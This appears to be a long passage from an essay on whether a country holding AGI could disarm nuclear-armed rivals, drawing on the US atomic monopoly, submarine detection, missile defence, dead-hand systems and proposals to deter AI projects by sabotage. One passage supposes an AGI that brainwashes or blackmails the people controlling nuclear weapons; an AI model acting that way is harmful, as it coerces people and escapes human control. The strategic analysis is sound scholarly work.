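| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 9.53 |

In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb more than three times as powerful as its entire 1949 stockpile. Even the low bomb counts for the early arsenal overstate how much of it was ready to use, because in the spring of 1947 the United States probably had parts for about seven bombs, and none was fully assembled.

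Delivering the bombs was another difficulty. In July 1948, during the Berlin crisis, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a warning to Stalin. Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that these bombers had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. By June 1950, the United States had more than 260 aircraft that could deliver atomic bombs to Soviet targets, but its monopoly had ended ten months earlier.

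Few Americans knew any of this. In a 1949 speech, Senator McMahon asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, and said that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others could answer (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010).

After the war, the Soviet Union cut its army from 500 divisions to 175 but gave the remaining ones more firepower and mobility. The Western powers had about 375,000 occupation troops in Germany and Austria and another 400,000 elsewhere in Western Europe, not counting Britain. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 175 divisions were the whole Soviet army and not only the part facing west. In May 1949 an American military committee reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The American war plan approved that December assumed that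 Western Europe would fall and that the Allies would have to fight their way back from Britain and North Africa, much as they had in 1944.

Although the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb, it could still retaliate against an American attack by sending the Red Army to overrun America's allies. Similarly, a country without AGI might still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

The monopoly didn't bring much diplomatic leverage either. Stalin was afraid of looking weak, so he adopted a policy he called "tenacity and steadfastness" and took a hard line at the foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945. Holloway thinks the bomb made him more cautious about war but also less willing to compromise. This is a reason to doubt that a sole holder of AGI could get its way just by having it. It would probably have to show that it could use its power with consequences it was willing to accept.

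### Bertrand Russell and the case for preventive war

Advocates of a preventive attack argued that the United States would never again have such an advantage, and that a war would be far worse once the Soviet Union had bombs. In 1947 James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, called the time before any rival could attack with weapons of mass destruction "our years of opportunity". Several generals favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. So did some journalists and intellectuals, whose arguments resembled present-day ones for attacking a rival's data centres. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed.

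The philosopher Bertrand Russell hoped that an American-led alliance could become powerful enough to tell the Soviet Union to accept international control or face war. Perkins (1994) distinguishes this conditional position from the view that the West should simply attack. Blitz argues in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* that Russell meant his threat to prevent a war, not to start one.

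But a threat commits its maker to carrying it out if the other side refuses, and Russell expected the Soviet Union to refuse. "I do not think the Russians will yield without war," he wrote to a correspondent, adding that he hoped he was wrong. According to The Spectator (1996), when John Freeman asked him in a 1959 BBC interview whether it was true that he had advocated a preventive war against the Soviet Union, Russell answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it."

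Russell's ultimatum was meant to overcome the commitment problem. If the Soviet Union could not trust American promises, the United States could impose an agreement while it still had the advantage. The plan could work only if Stalin believed that the Americans were able and willing to win the war they threatened, which their own planners doubted.

### Why the United States did not attack

According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the United States did not start a preventive war partly because it was too weak. It had few bombs and had sent most of its soldiers home. Soviet atomic facilities were scattered, and American intelligence was too poor to identify good targets. A limited strike would probably have led to a general war, with millions of Soviet deaths, hundreds of thousands or more among America's allies, and tens of thousands of American combat deaths.

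There were also signs of restraint. The public was tired of war, and some officials thought an unprovoked attack would violate American principles. Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war was widespread among military leaders, but they often spoke of it cryptically because it meant striking first.

American officials underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb, which may also have helped to keep the peace. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. According to a wartime joke in Washington, the Russians couldn't deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. If officials had known how close the Soviet Union was to a bomb, they might have felt more pressure to act.

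Public support for preventive war grew noticeably only after 1950, when the monopoly was already over. Time's *Background For War* summarized the case for it that year: American superiority was as great as it would ever be, because more bombs would add little once both countries had enough. Some senior officers still thought preventive war realistic a few years later. Eisenhower rejected it at a press conference in 1954, citing "all sorts of reasons, moral and political and everything else".

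Eisenhower's refusal is better evidence of restraint than Truman's, because by the end of 1953 the United States had 1,169 nuclear weapons by the Department of Energy's count, nearly seven times as many as in 1949. But the Soviet Union had ended the American monopoly in 1949, before the United States had enough bombs for an easy victory. An AGI that could disarm every rival with few losses would give its holder both a monopoly and the means to win easily.

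### How quickly the others caught up

The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in these years:

| Country | First test |
|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 |
| Britain | October 1952 |
| France | February 1960 |
| China | October 1964 |

The gaps between these dates make the technology look harder to copy than it was, because the countries didn't all start at once. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Stalin ordered the crash programme, which is about as long as the American monopoly lasted. Britain needed almost six years from its decision in January 1947, and France just over five from its decision in December 1954.

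Spies shortened that time. Fuchs had worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, and Brown thinks the information he passed on largely explains why the Soviet Union could test an implosion bomb in 1949. The Americans also helped by publishing an official account in August 1945 of how they had made the bomb, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had supported publication, but he removed a passage about an unexpected problem in the reactors from a later edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed the omission.

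Even with stolen knowledge, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors. It tested its first bomb twenty months later than its government had planned, and it had no plutonium for a second until November 1949. A spy who copied an AGI would skip most of the work of finding materials and building facilities.

### From a monopoly to two second-strike forces

The Soviet test did not create mutual assured destruction (MAD). A few bombs on a few airfields would have been a tempting target, and Wohlstetter still warned in 1959 that deterrence was not automatic. Holloway writes that each side had a strong incentive to strike first in the 1950s, because the United States might have destroyed a large part of the Soviet long-range force and the Soviet Union might have lost most of that force if it waited.

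The two countries made their forces safer by changing how they based and delivered their weapons. Eisenhower sped up work on long-range missiles, missiles that could be hidden on submarines, and satellites that could show what weapons the Soviet Union had. By 1962 the United States had 203 intercontinental missiles and 144 submarine-launched missiles, against 36 and 72 for the Soviet Union. It also had about eight times as many nuclear weapons in total.

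Tan's claim that by 1960 neither side could act without fear of reprisal fits the American deterrent better than the Soviet one. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Kennedy administration explored a limited first strike on Soviet nuclear forces. A durable balance became technically possible only in the early to mid-1960s, and neither government was ever sure it would last.

For more than a decade after 1949, the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate was uncertain, yet the United States did not attack. Holloway gives several reasons. Neither side believed that it could escape all retaliation. A preemptive strike required reliable warning of an enemy attack, and a mistake would mean starting an unnecessary war. From the mid-1950s, leaders on both sides also knew that their counterparts regarded nuclear war as unacceptable. A rival's deterrent may therefore work even if it isn't secure, as long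 as an attacker can't be sure of destroying all of it.

### What AGI would change

Having atomic bombs did very little to help the United States design better ones. It tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union did so in November 1955. The American lead was four years for the atomic bomb and three for the hydrogen bomb, or only nine months counting the less advanced hydrogen bomb the Soviets tested in August 1953. In an intelligence explosion, a four-year lead could grow instead of shrinking.

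Extra nuclear weapons are also worth less to a country that can already retaliate after any attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further progress in AI would stop bringing a strategic advantage. However, they note that AI research is more open and international than bomb research was, and costs less to enter. These differences might prevent a monopoly like the American one from arising, or end it sooner.

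The refusal to share with Britain carries over to AGI more easily than the absence of conquest does. The same fear of leaks, wish to keep an advantage and power of a legislature to undo a president's promises would apply. But a new holder might not be short of weapons or targets. The war plans of 1949 suggest that weakness alone could have stopped the United States from attacking, so they don't show what Truman would have done if he could have won quickly and with few losses. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading too much into a single case, since one large shock could have changed the outcome. They speculate, for instance, that with better intelligence and in the right circumstances Truman might have considered a strike before the Soviet test.

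## Whether AGI could disarm a nuclear-armed rival

In 1949 American war planners doubted that atomic bombs could defeat a country that had none. A government with exclusive access to AGI would face a harder target, because its main rivals own nuclear weapons and have spent decades making sure that some would survive an attack. A rival could still strike back unless the AGI found or disabled all of its weapons.

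### What a disarming attack has to achieve

An attacker could prevent retaliation by destroying a rival's entire nuclear arsenal in what strategists call a "splendid first strike". Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence for *Foreign Affairs*, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that an attacker could also cut the communications that carry the launch order, or build defences that stop the missiles in flight. An attacker would probably try all three together, since each could make up for gaps in the others.

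Missile silos don't move, so an attacker knows where they are, but it needs almost a direct hit to destroy one. Submarines and mobile launchers are hard to find but vulnerable once found. The attacker also has very little time because, as Pimpale (2026) notes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, many nuclear powers plan to launch as soon as their sensors detect incoming missiles. A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, though one fired on a low path from a submarine could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes.

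An attack can be very effective and still fail. Suppose a country has 200 warheads that it could deliver. If an attack destroys 95% of them, 10 are left. Even if the attacker's missile defences have a 90% chance of stopping each one, the attacker will more likely than not lose a city:

| Share of the arsenal destroyed | Warheads left | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 88% |
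| 95% | 10 | 65% |
| 99% | 2 | 19% |

Warheads also tend to survive in groups. A single submarine can carry as many as 200, according to Winter-Levy. Say the country keeps its 200 warheads on four submarines, 50 on each, and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each submarine before it fires. On average, 10 warheads still survive, but the attacker now has an 81% chance of sinking all four submarines and a 19% chance of facing at least 50 warheads.

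Experts disagree about whether a nearly perfect attack is worth anything. Winter-Levy says most academics think it isn't, because the few weapons that got through would still be devastating. American governments have long followed a policy of damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, an AGI that raised the success rate from 50% to 95% would give its owner some leverage in a crisis, because the owner's threats to escalate would be more believable. How much damage a government would accept is a political judgement that may depend on the leader and the stakes.

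### The case that AGI could do it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that AGI could disarm a nuclear-armed rival in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects billions of automated scientists to make decades of military progress in a few years. Improved sensors would locate even the quietest submarines, and millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would sneak into enemy territory and sabotage its nuclear forces. Robot factories might produce thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance and that a lead of months might be enough.

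Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991, when he estimates the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in technology. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He also mentions an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, 99% of which Israel and its allies intercepted. Both examples show how much a technological lead can achieve in a conventional war. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and intercepting 99% of 300 missiles still lets three through, which would be a failed defence if they carried nuclear warheads.

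Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries in many ways while their nuclear deterrents still worked. With a "strategic monopoly", it could disarm them and decide their fate. Their list of possible "superweapons" includes some of each kind:

| Dominance below the nuclear level | Threats to the nuclear deterrent itself |
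|---|---|
| A cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure | Sensors that make the ocean "transparent" and reveal submarines |
| New devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse | A way to locate every mobile missile launcher |
| Next-generation drones | A missile defence that stops all retaliation |

They also imagine an AI system that confuses an enemy with elaborate deceptions, and they allow for weapons that nobody can foresee. They don't estimate how likely any of this is. The distinction is still useful, because a country could have every weapon in the left-hand column and be unable to risk a nuclear war.

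Pimpale's version is more modest and easier to check. It requires AI systems that do most of the engineering work now done by people, but it doesn't require robots or new physics. Pimpale argues that cost has been the main obstacle to a disarming attack, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper. The leading country could then afford vast networks of satellites, underwater drones and interceptors, while a rival with weaker AI struggled to pay for countermeasures.

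### Finding the submarines and launchers

Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and the ocean distorts it and is full of other noise. Engineers also design submarines to be as quiet as possible. Winter-Levy says that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with one another.

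An AI system could help find submarines by combining faint clues, such as sonar recordings, the disturbance a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and the wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Pimpale suggests gathering far more clues from space. Radar satellites can detect the wake in some conditions, and satellites with lasers might detect even a stationary submarine down to 200 metres, though only in clear weather. Underwater drones would then have to follow each submarine, because satellites would lose track of it.

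The most thorough recent study, Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026), concludes that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. Sanchez examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI that processes the sound picked up by passive sonar improved detection, and that the improvement was gradual. This contradicts Pimpale's optimism about satellites. Even if the lasers worked, an attacker would need clear skies over every submarine at about the same time.

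Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering, disagrees, writing that the ocean "is becoming transparent to the eyes of machines". DW reports that a Chinese team is working towards a detection network that would scan the ocean in real time and learn from submarines' attempts to evade it. If the team succeeded, Sanchez's conclusion would be wrong, but the team's aim is weak evidence that such a network can be built.

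A forecast in decades also presumably assumes roughly the present pace of research. If AGI made research ten times faster, twenty years of progress in sensors might take two. But seawater would still block radar, and someone would still have to build the sensors and install them, including in waters the rival patrols.

Some missile submarine fleets are easier to find than others. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Chinese and Russian missile submarines still stay close to home, in places such as the South China Sea and the Barents Sea, according to Stefanick (2025). A hunter there has less water to search but comes within range of the defender's attack submarines, ships and aircraft. American missile submarines can hide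 in two open oceans, so if China had the AGI, it would have to search a larger area than the United States would.

Mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles between hiding places, are a more promising target for AI. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. It can train software on pictures of the launchers, since China parades some of them through Beijing. An attacker would probably bombard the whole area where a launcher might be, so the software could save a lot of warheads by narrowing that area, even if it couldn't find the launcher's exact position.

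The defender's countermeasures are often cheap. It can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, move its real ones at night or under cloud, and drive them faster. In a crisis, it could also shoot down the satellites tracking them. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. Lalwani expects the attacker to respond, so a country that hides its launchers well today can't assume the same methods will work in five years.

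### Cutting off the order to launch

An attacker that couldn't find every weapon might still stop a government from using them by attacking its command system. The American system has more than 150 parts, including early-warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI might help an attacker track mobile command posts, but it wouldn't help much against a bunker 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

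Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to help disarm a nuclear-armed rival, and also the hardest to assess. Pimpale notes that Anthropic's Mythos model has shown how well AI can discover software vulnerabilities. He doubts that an attacker could take over a launch-on-warning system outright, but thinks it might confuse or delay one. An hour's delay could be valuable if it gave the attacker time to destroy the launchers and submarines.

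Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons aren't networked, so nobody can hack them directly, although an AI system might get into the systems that transmit launch orders. Governments can also keep their most important computers disconnected from outside networks. This precaution, called an air gap, isn't perfect. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian plant that had no internet connection. An air gap also offers no protection from an insider whom the attacker has bribed or blackmailed.

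Malware has to stay hidden in a command system until the day of the attack, because a defender who found it earlier might conclude that war was coming. Some countries have also arranged to retaliate even if nobody can give the order. A British submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens if they conclude that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may tell the commander to retaliate. Cutting the submarine's communications could therefore cause the attack that the enemy wanted to prevent.

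### Stopping the missiles that are left

Missile defence has to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at twenty times the speed of sound and hit them, all within half an hour. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

A large arsenal can overwhelm the defence because missiles and decoys are cheaper than interceptors. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so a country that spends $1 billion on a thousand more missiles forces its opponent to spend $10 billion. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, countering the same thousand missiles would cost only $100 million.

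But that is a hundredfold fall in price, and Pimpale forecasts a fall of about tenfold. An interceptor would then cost $1 million, the same as a missile, and a few convincing decoys on each missile would put the defence at a disadvantage again.

Even a tenfold fall would be hard to achieve. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development, 21% to 22% on administration and sales, and 31% to 51% on production. If AI did all the research and office work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require production costs to drop by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale thinks production costs would fall too, because the price of many components largely reflects the cost of designing and testing them. For example, a device that satellites use to determine their orientation can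 cost over $100,000, although its parts may be worth only a few thousand.

The forecast also assumes that the rival's costs stay constant, but a rival only months behind in AI would soon get most of the same savings.

A perfect shield against missiles wouldn't stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross an ocean by itself. A country could also smuggle small bombs into an enemy's cities before a war, much as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. An attacker would therefore also need to search its own ports and territory.

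### Thousands of steps and no rehearsal

In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the bargaining theorist Fearon doubts that AGI could overcome all these difficulties at once. A disarming attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps carried out by sensors, missiles, software and people. Nobody could test the whole operation beforehand, so Fearon can't see how even an AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

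Suppose an attack has 1,000 steps, all of which must work. It would succeed 37% of the time if each step were 99.9% reliable, and 90% of the time if each were 99.99% reliable. A government would have to tell these two cases apart before deciding to attack, although the failure rates per step differ by less than one in a thousand. Backup systems would improve the odds, but the attacker would also be relying on untested estimates of their reliability.

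An attacker could rehearse some of the work, for example by following a rival's submarines for months and checking its predictions whenever one returned to port. But it couldn't rehearse destroying all of them within minutes, or find out how the rival would behave once it expected an attack. Simulations could fill some of the gap, but they would depend on what the attacker knew about some of the world's most closely guarded secrets.

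Fearon also argues that there are things no intelligence can work out. If a general picks a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, an AGI can't predict the choice, because it doesn't have the information. A submarine captain could choose a route the same way, and the AGI would then have to detect the submarine because it couldn't deduce the submarine's location. The RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further and argues that combining all the sensor data for a splendid first strike may be computationally impossible for any machine. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far.

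These arguments don't rule out an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, and Fearon admits he has no answer to that. He objects to letting such possibilities settle the argument, since no policy would work against an AGI that can do anything. That is a fair complaint about method, but it doesn't show that an AGI couldn't brainwash or blackmail people, and people already blackmail each other.

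Even if advisers promised complete success, a leader might not believe them. Lalwani imagines an official telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. The president would be risking American cities on the system having correctly identified every decoy. Winter-Levy adds that leaders know what a nuclear war would look like, but nobody knows how bad it would be if another country won the race to AGI.

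Cold War planners expected a disarming attack to kill tens of millions of people with fallout. Pimpale thinks more accurate missiles could make such an attack possible with much smaller warheads and reduce the death toll to tens of thousands. If so, moral revulsion would be less likely to prevent an attack than it was in the 1950s, and the defender would depend more on the attacker's doubts about success.

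### How a threatened state might protect its deterrent

A country that feared being disarmed would probably act before knowing whether Fearon was right. Some of its options are fairly safe, such as building more decoys or improving its codes. Fearon suggests combining encryption with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. Missile submarines could also patrol large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy navies could not reach them.

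Other options would make an accidental war more likely. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear launch, as far as the public knows, which is a weakness if drones could assassinate the president. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a frightened government might give launch authority to more people. It might also build a "dead hand" that fires the arsenal automatically unless someone sends a coded signal at regular intervals. A government that couldn't send the signal, for instance because of a power failure, could start a nuclear war by accident.

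The Soviet Union built something close to this, called Perimeter. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, most accounts agree that if the system detected a nuclear attack, it would try to contact the general staff. If nobody replied, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets that broadcast the order to fire. Experts disagree about exactly how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

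An automatic system depends on the accuracy of its warning sensors. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the warning was an error and reported a malfunction. An AI system in his place would have had to learn from simulated attacks, because there is no data from real ones.

Goldstein and Salib describe an even more desperate measure. A weak state could hide a stockpile of nuclear weapons in a remote part of its own territory and threaten to detonate it all at once, which might cause a nuclear winter. Missile defence could not prevent this, because the state would not need to launch any missiles. But the state would be threatening to destroy itself along with everyone else, so its enemies might not believe the threat.

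*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the more confident a country is in its ability to retaliate, the less likely it is to automate its nuclear forces in dangerous ways. Rendall and colleagues likewise expect automated launch to appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. If they are right, the countries furthest behind in the AGI race would be the most tempted to remove people from the decision to launch.

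Promises to keep a person in control offer limited protection. The United States and China agreed in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that the nuclear powers have not agreed on what human control means and have no way to hold each other to it. Even an AGI that could not disarm a rival could make nuclear war more likely if it frightened that rival into automating its response.

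### What nuclear weapons would not prevent

If the loser's deterrent survived, the winner could not safely invade it, however much richer or better armed the winner became. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose nuclear weapons make it fairly secure against invasion even though the United States, China and South Korea all have vastly larger economies. The weapons have also helped it resist American pressure to give them up. Fearon argues that a war between great powers before 1945 was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent.

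Few countries would accept a high risk of nuclear war over the distant proxy wars that Goldstein and Salib expect a country with AGI to win. American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion didn't threaten the survival of the United States. There could be many more wars of this kind without a much greater risk of nuclear war, as long as the country with AGI stayed out of its nuclear rivals' territory.

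Taiwan is a difficult case between these extremes. If China got AGI first, better targeting might help it disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion. The United States would then have to decide how much risk of nuclear war to accept in defending Taiwan.

But the winner's advantage in conventional war may be smaller than it appears. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the research centre Perry World House, argues that even with smarter and faster decisions, a perfect strategist would lose some of the time because armies avoid being predictable. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 looks brilliant now, but the French and British could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. Weisiger thinks an AGI might identify the best gamble available, but that gamble could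 still fail.

Speed also has limits. In Ukraine, each side answered the other's drones with jamming and nets. Modern firepower destroys equipment so quickly that an army led by AGI would need a constant supply of new machines, so factory output would limit what it could do. Weisiger concludes that AGI would widen the gap between modern armies and backward ones but give a smaller advantage over another advanced army. On this account, the first-mover advantage is smaller than people who expect "wonder weapons" suppose.

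Fearon mostly agrees, and guesses that once several countries have AGI it will favour defenders, since attackers have to cross open ground in front of better-aimed weapons. But he thinks a sole holder could greatly strengthen a conventional attack, at least for a short time, if its AGI could shut down an enemy's military communications while keeping its own secure. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. Weisiger's argument from Ukraine may not apply to a sole holder either, because the two armies there have adapted at roughly similar speeds. An army facing an opponent that improved ten times faster might not find an answer to one new weapon before the next appeared.

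The winner could also use money and cyberattacks to pressure a nuclear rival without fighting. Winter-Levy doubts that this would achieve much on the matters the rival cares about most. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times the economic output of North Korea, yet neither Russia nor North Korea has given way on such matters. Those cases don't test the most powerful weapon Hendrycks and colleagues list, a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure overnight. However, using it might provoke nuclear retaliation.

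### Whether the lead would outrun the countermeasures

Much of the disagreement is about speed. Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than the threatened countries adapt. If it does, there will be periods when their arsenals are vulnerable. He and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive if AI improves gradually, but they are much less certain it would survive an intelligence explosion that takes weeks or months.

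Some countermeasures are slow. The US Navy formally began building the first of its new Columbia-class missile submarines in 2020 and is due to complete it in 2031, and even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that defence planners have relied on science advancing at a pace these programmes can match, and that AI will make it advance too fast for them. If a six-month head start gave one country a five-year lead in research, the other could not redesign its submarines in time, but it could put up nets, disperse its launchers and keep more bombers in the air much sooner.

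Unless AGI transformed manufacturing, the attacker would also need years to fill an ocean with sensors or put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit. Its rivals would see this happening. But if an AI system learned to find launchers or submarines in data that the United States already collects, other countries might never know. That would be the most dangerous kind of breakthrough, because nobody would start on countermeasures to a threat they hadn't noticed.

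Armed forces would still need time to test such a system and work it into their plans, which Winter-Levy expects would slow even a country whose technology changed overnight. But similar bureaucracy would slow the defender, which might not know it had to hurry.

A defender can depend less on good warning of an attack by preparing several different ways to retaliate. Generous and colleagues, at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, think this is safer than trying to fix each weakness in the present forces. The United States has already developed options that it chose not to deploy, and an enemy would need different methods to defeat them than it would use against the present forces. Generous and colleagues believe constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, at the risk of starting an arms race.

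## Threatening sabotage before anyone has AGI, and the alternatives

A country that doubts its nuclear weapons would survive a rival's AGI can attack the rival's project while it still consists of engineers, power lines and data centres. Some strategists want to build a system of deterrence on this threat. Their critics think it would be more likely to start a war.

### Why a rival might attack

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing to superintelligence also gives rivals a reason to attack whoever is ahead. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and governments know it, the Chinese and Russian governments must see an American project as a threat to their existence. They could let it finish and be at the mercy of the United States, or attack it and risk a war. A limited attack with cyberweapons or conventional missiles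 might seem less risky than letting the project finish, since the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear war.

According to Katzke and Futerman, a country could race without a serious risk of war only in three situations:

- Its rivals haven't realized how much superintelligence matters. But then they aren't racing, and the main argument for racing is that they are.
- It can hide how far it has got. This is unlikely, because rivals can watch its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers.
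- Its rivals think they may well win, so they would rather keep racing than fight. The race then has to be dangerously close, and nobody can spare time for safety.

The first situation is less contradictory than it sounds. A government might race for economic growth, or because it expects its rivals to recognize AGI's importance later, and it would be safe from attack until they did. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller suggests a fourth possibility, that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal the results and put them to better use. In that case, an attack would destroy what China hoped to copy.

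A race to AGI produces no lead if foreign spies can steal the system, but security tight enough to stop them gives their governments more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman add that a project that moves everything into a few guarded sites is easier to destroy in a single attack.

They also explain why a government might build superintelligence anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. If the United States considers all these outcomes equally bad, building is the smaller risk. But the example leaves out the danger of an attack. If building also had a 15% chance of provoking an equally bad war, the total risk would be 23.5%, and the United States would do better to hold back.

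### Prevention instead of punishment

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use this fear to keep the peace. Under their proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. A country acts before its rival has AGI, so unlike under mutual assured destruction (MAD), it doesn't need to be able to retaliate afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

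Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM turns the logic of MAD upside down. Nuclear peace came from each side's inability to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM is a standing threat to strike first. The two systems also need different things in order to work:

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a country must detect | A nuclear attack | The kind of research going on inside a rival's data centres |
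| When it acts | After the attack | When AI systems start to do AI research by themselves |
| What it must be able to do | Retaliate with weapons that survived | Disable the project in time |
| What the rival must understand | That an attack means its own destruction | That small acts of sabotage are warnings of larger ones |
| What happens as each side hides and protects its assets | Deterrence gets stronger | Deterrence gets weaker |

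The threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. In an earlier essay, Mazarr, Mueller and their colleague Iskander Rehman pointed out that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose rivals wreck it. For example, a project that costs 5 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded is worth starting unless sabotage has at least a 95% chance of stopping it. The AI research institute MIRI concludes in *Refining MAIM* that the proposal in its current form doesn't meet the established conditions for stable deterrence.

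Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a country that races anyway. The country would have to spend money on protection instead of research, it might choose less dangerous methods, and its refusal to stop would reveal its intentions. That is a reasonable defence, but if the threat doesn't deter the country, the sabotage itself has to work repeatedly. If the project always starts over, sabotage with a 90% chance of success each time has a 41% chance of failing at least once in five attempts.

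### Seeing the project and knowing when to act

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks governments can estimate roughly how much computing power their rivals have, because large data centres are expensive, use a lot of electricity and depend on chips from a few manufacturers. Finding out what the computers are doing is much harder. A country can run a data centre on foreign soil, the same machines can do many different jobs, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. Hendrycks and Khoja expect spies to supply the missing information at first, because security at most AI companies is poor. Later, governments could agree to inspections and to technology that verifies where chips are.

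A country that knew what its rival was doing would still have to decide when the rival had gone too far. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that MAD has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. For AI, Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems develop the next generation without human help. AI agents already do a large part of the programming at AI companies, so a project would probably approach this line gradually, and its own managers might disagree about whether they had crossed it.

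Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" is too vague to serve as a red line, but they don't think a line has to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, but nobody has tested them by taking down the power grid. The comparison is weak because a government knows when its own power grid has failed but would have to infer from outside that a rival had automated its research.

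There may also be little time to act. Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years, and that countries could choose an earlier red line. In Bostrom's second example, the last stage took three months. A government would have to notice the change, agree on what it meant and carry out the sabotage in that time. An earlier red line would give it more time, but it would also be threatening projects that were further from being dangerous.

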